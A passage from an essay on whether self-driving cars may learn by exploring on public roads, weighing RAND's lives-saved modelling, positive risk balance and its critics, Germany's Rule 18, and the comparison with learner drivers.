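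An epsilon-greedy car would break this rule almost every time it acted at random, because it has no evidence that the random action is as safe as the one it rates highest. The rule does allow a car to explore when good evidence suggests that its options are equally safe. For example, if a car has two such ways of passing a parked van, it can try both without denying anyone the best available driving. A high estimated reward is not enough evidence of safety, because a manoeuvre can earn more reward by saving time.

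A European Commission expert group set a stricter standard for open-road testing in its *20 Recommendations* of 2020, saying that experiments with new technology should not put road users' lives in danger. Read literally, this would rule out testing even a frozen policy, since no test on a public road is free of risk. But the group also asked for clear standards and stepwise methods for road testing, so it presumably meant that developers should reduce the danger before testing on public roads.

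### Lives saved by early deployment

The best-known argument for accepting some risk now comes from *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Kalra and David Groves. They compared a policy of allowing automated cars onto the market when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with a policy of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In simplified form, their model calculates the deaths in year *t* as

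$$D_t = M_t\big[(1-s_t)\,h_t + s_t\,a_t\big]$$

where *M* is the number of miles that all vehicles drive, *s* is the share driven by automated cars, and *h* and *a* are the deaths per mile caused by human drivers and automated cars. The lives saved are the difference between this and a future without automated cars.

Suppose 40,000 people would otherwise die in a year. Automated cars that are 10% safer and drive 1% of the miles save 40 lives. If they are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles, they save 28,800. Most of the benefit therefore comes late, and the argument for starting early is that both adoption and improvement will then happen sooner. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two examples:

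| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first sale | 10% better than the average human | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves compared introducing self-driving cars early with introducing them later, across 500 scenarios. In the early case, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Early introduction saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios and in the long term in all of them.

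Users of the model supply their own assumptions about how fast the cars spread and improve, as Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, so its results are not forecasts. Kalra thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry. RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, and said this did not influence the work.

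The result depends heavily on whether cars need widespread deployment to improve. *The Enemy of Good* found that waiting would cause no extra deaths only if safety improved quickly without widespread deployment, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible. Such improvement is more plausible now that companies can simulate billions of miles of driving. Simulators still misrepresent how people react, so they cannot entirely replace driving on real roads, but waiting would probably cause fewer extra deaths than seemed likely in 2017.

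The argument supports releasing a system that really is already safer than people, but it doesn't follow that the system may also act at random. A car that is 10% safer than a human driver has only that 10% to spare. In the earlier example, where one decision in a thousand is random, exploration would use up the whole margin if one random action in 6.3 million caused a crash of average severity.

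In RAND's explanation, too, the cars improve by experiencing different roads, weather and situations, not by acting at random. A frozen policy can collect that experience while driving as well as it can. Goedicke and colleagues mention a Google car that met a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom. A simulator designer would probably not have thought of that situation, which is a good reason to drive on real roads, but the car did not have to do anything unusual to encounter it.

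In a 2016 commentary, Kalra goes further and asks whether cars "not quite as safe as human drivers" might save more lives overall by improving faster. Someone could defend exploration in the same way. Suppose automated cars drive 1% of all miles and exploration adds 400 deaths in a year, as many as human drivers would cause over that distance. Later, when the cars drive 10% of all miles, improving them from 10% safer than human drivers to 90% safer saves 3,200 lives a year. Exploration would then make up for the 400 deaths if it brought that improvement forward by about six weeks.

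On numbers alone, even deadly exploration could be justified, but only if the six weeks came from the random actions themselves, beyond what the developer could learn from frozen policies, recordings, simulation and test tracks. That benefit is speculative, while the deaths would be fairly certain. None of the studies of learning on real cars described earlier measured such a gain, and crashes are so rare that a learner gets little from them.

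In *Selling AI*, Bailey and Erickson (2019) argue that advocates use estimates of lives saved in a misleading attempt to divert attention from other ways of making roads safer. Learning cars can be compared with these other measures as well as with today's traffic. Emergency braking on ordinary cars, for example, could prevent some of the same deaths without experimenting on anybody.

### Positive risk balance and its critics

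Rule 2 of Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) allows automated cars to be licensed only if they are expected to cause less harm overall than human driving. The Commission, a government-appointed panel that included lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car industry executives, calls this "a positive balance of risks". Engineers now usually call it positive risk balance.

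The Commission also explains why lowering the average risk can be fair to the people who are harmed. It compares programming a car to minimise the number of victims with compulsory vaccination, which injures a few people but lowers the risk for everyone when nobody yet knows who will be injured. It defends such programming on condition that it reduces every road user's risk equally. This partly answers the objection about consent, since imposing something on people is easier to justify if it makes each of them safer. But a car that explores at random makes the people around it less safe for now, and those who benefit later may be different people.

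Average safety can also improve while some groups become less safe. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine automated cars that halve total road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. The United States has about 40,000 road deaths a year, roughly 7,500 of them pedestrians. In this scenario, the total would fall to 20,000 because car occupants would be far safer, but 15,000 of those killed would be pedestrians.

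Exploration could easily endanger people outside the car. The hazards in Jha and colleagues' targeted fault tests were nearly always collisions with pedestrians. An odd manoeuvre at low speed may do little harm to a passenger with a seat belt and airbags but kill someone crossing the road. The developer's choice of test area also determines who faces the risk. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department took place near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The count shows how unevenly testing can affect a city, but it isn't evidence that the cars drove worse there, because the district also has an unusually large number of emergency calls.

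*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes another way an average can mislead, called a risk subsidy. Suppose a new car's emergency braking prevents 30% of crashes, but its driving software causes new crashes equal to 20% of the original number. The car still has 10% fewer crashes than average, but it would have 30% fewer with the software turned off. A company could likewise use good brakes to offset the added risk of exploration, and its cars would pass a test based only on the average. A fair test would compare each car with the same car running the best available frozen policy.

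Koopman and Widen also object to moving risk from future road users to present ones. Early deployment does this if the first cars are more dangerous than human drivers, and exploration does it deliberately. They would require a positive risk balance, but also that no vulnerable group faces more danger than before and that the car doesn't drive in a way that would count as negligent in a person. A human driver who swerved towards a cyclist as an experiment would clearly be negligent, even if the experiment might save many lives.

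Koopman has since developed this into a list of separate conditions. In a 2025 interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, he argued that developers should reach an acceptable level of safety before they optimise anything. His 2026 essay *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* adds conditions such as defensive driving and obeying traffic rules, and does not allow a good result on one to make up for failing another. Under these conditions, a developer would have to show that its cars met every one of them while exploring.

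Under this approach, each added condition can block a system that would save many lives. Koopman and Widen accept that preventing shifts in risk may limit the safety benefit. Compliance is also hard to check. If a regulator tests 20 groups of road users for increased danger, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nobody is worse off. Splitting the data into groups also leaves fewer crashes in each, so a real increase takes longer to detect. A regulator could reasonably tolerate small, uncertain differences between groups after the release of a much safer system. It has less reason to tolerate them during exploration, because a developer can avoid that added danger by exploring elsewhere.

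### Rule 18 and self-learning cars

The German Commission's report distinguishes learning systems, which engineers train during development, from self-learning systems, which also improve while in use. Rule 18 permits self-learning in vehicles only to the extent that it produces "safety gains". The system must also meet the safety requirements for functions that affect vehicle control and must not undermine the Commission's other rules.

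The rule doesn't specify when the gains must occur, so a developer could claim that a few crashes now will produce a safer car in five years. That claim is hard to defend under Rule 2, which puts the protection of individuals ahead of utilitarian considerations. Rule 5 also calls for defensive driving that poses as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. A random action near a pedestrian violates Rule 5 whenever the car could act more safely.

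To satisfy the requirement about vehicle control, a developer would have to show that the car stays safe after every update and during every trial. The developer could try to show this with a verified filter and evidence that the filter's assumptions hold on the roads in question. Free exploration has no filter, so its developer could not argue this way.

Rule 9 adds that people who create the risks of travel must not sacrifice those who are not involved. The Commission wrote this for unavoidable crashes, so applying it to learning extends its scope. But the principle seems to apply more strongly to exploration, since the developer can avoid the danger by turning exploration off.

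The Commission's explanation of the rule is stricter than the rule itself. In it, the Commission recommended not using self-learning in safety-critical functions until there is enough certainty that such systems assess situations correctly. With the technology of 2017, the Commission could imagine self-learning only in functions with no direct effect on safety, such as adapting the car's controls and displays to a driver's habits.

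These are ethical recommendations without legal force, and the Commission based its caution on the state of the technology, so better evidence could change the answer. Rule 18 also recommends passing relevant scenarios to a central catalogue run by a neutral body. If a company were allowed to explore, other developers could learn from its mistakes without exposing more people to them.

### The comparison with learner drivers

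Society already lets beginners practise on public roads, although they sometimes hurt people. RAND describes the choice about automated cars as either admitting them when they drive like teenagers or waiting until they drive like professionals. If a 17-year-old may learn in traffic, it can seem unfair to forbid an automated car from doing the same.

A learner driver starts with far more relevant knowledge than Kendall and colleagues' car, which started with random weights. Someone who has never driven knows what a child is, expects a child to chase a ball and understands that a collision could kill. A learner who brakes late or turns too wide is still trying to drive well. Modern driving policies also start with a lot of knowledge, from recordings and simulation, so they resemble a learner much more than that car did. Random exploration removes most of this resemblance, because the car then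 acts without using that knowledge.

Like a safety driver, a driving instructor can take over, and may have a second brake pedal. But an instructor can also say "slow down, there's a school ahead" before anything goes wrong. An instructor can usually see from the learner's eyes and hands what the learner is about to do, whereas a safety driver finds out about a random action only when the car takes it.

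People also need very little practice. Fifty hours of practice at 30 mph comes to 1,500 miles. Apple's self-play policy had to drive about 37,000 times as far before all the cars in one test could merge. The comparison is extreme because the policy learned from nothing and had to handle many kinds of traffic at once. Machines can learn simple tasks quickly, as the Twizy did when it learned to follow a lane in 15 minutes. But the skills that matter most around other people seem to take them much longer.

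An examiner can infer less from one initial test about how a learning car will drive a month later than about how a new human driver will. A neural network might forget how to respond to a cyclist as it learns to merge more confidently, but people don't usually forget in this way. This difference weakens the argument that learning cars don't need repeated testing because new drivers also keep learning after they pass and aren't retested after every trip.

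Letting young people drive is also more necessary than letting a system learn on public roads. Koopman argues that American society accepts young drivers because of how it is organised and because most of them become safer within a few years. They are a small minority, and more experienced drivers often compensate for their mistakes. He asks what would happen if every car in a city drove like an 18-year-old. The roads could become more dangerous for a long time, even though no single car had a defect that a regulator could order the company to fix.

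Unlike a human learner's bad habit, a fault in a shared driving policy affects every car that runs it. Waymo's school bus recall, for example, covered 3,067 vehicles. But sharing also means that a fleet, unlike human learners, needs to learn each lesson only once. A developer could therefore confine the learning to a few supervised cars and test the result before releasing it to the others in stages. If every customer's car explored separately, the public would be exposed to the mistakes of thousands of inexperienced systems at the same time.
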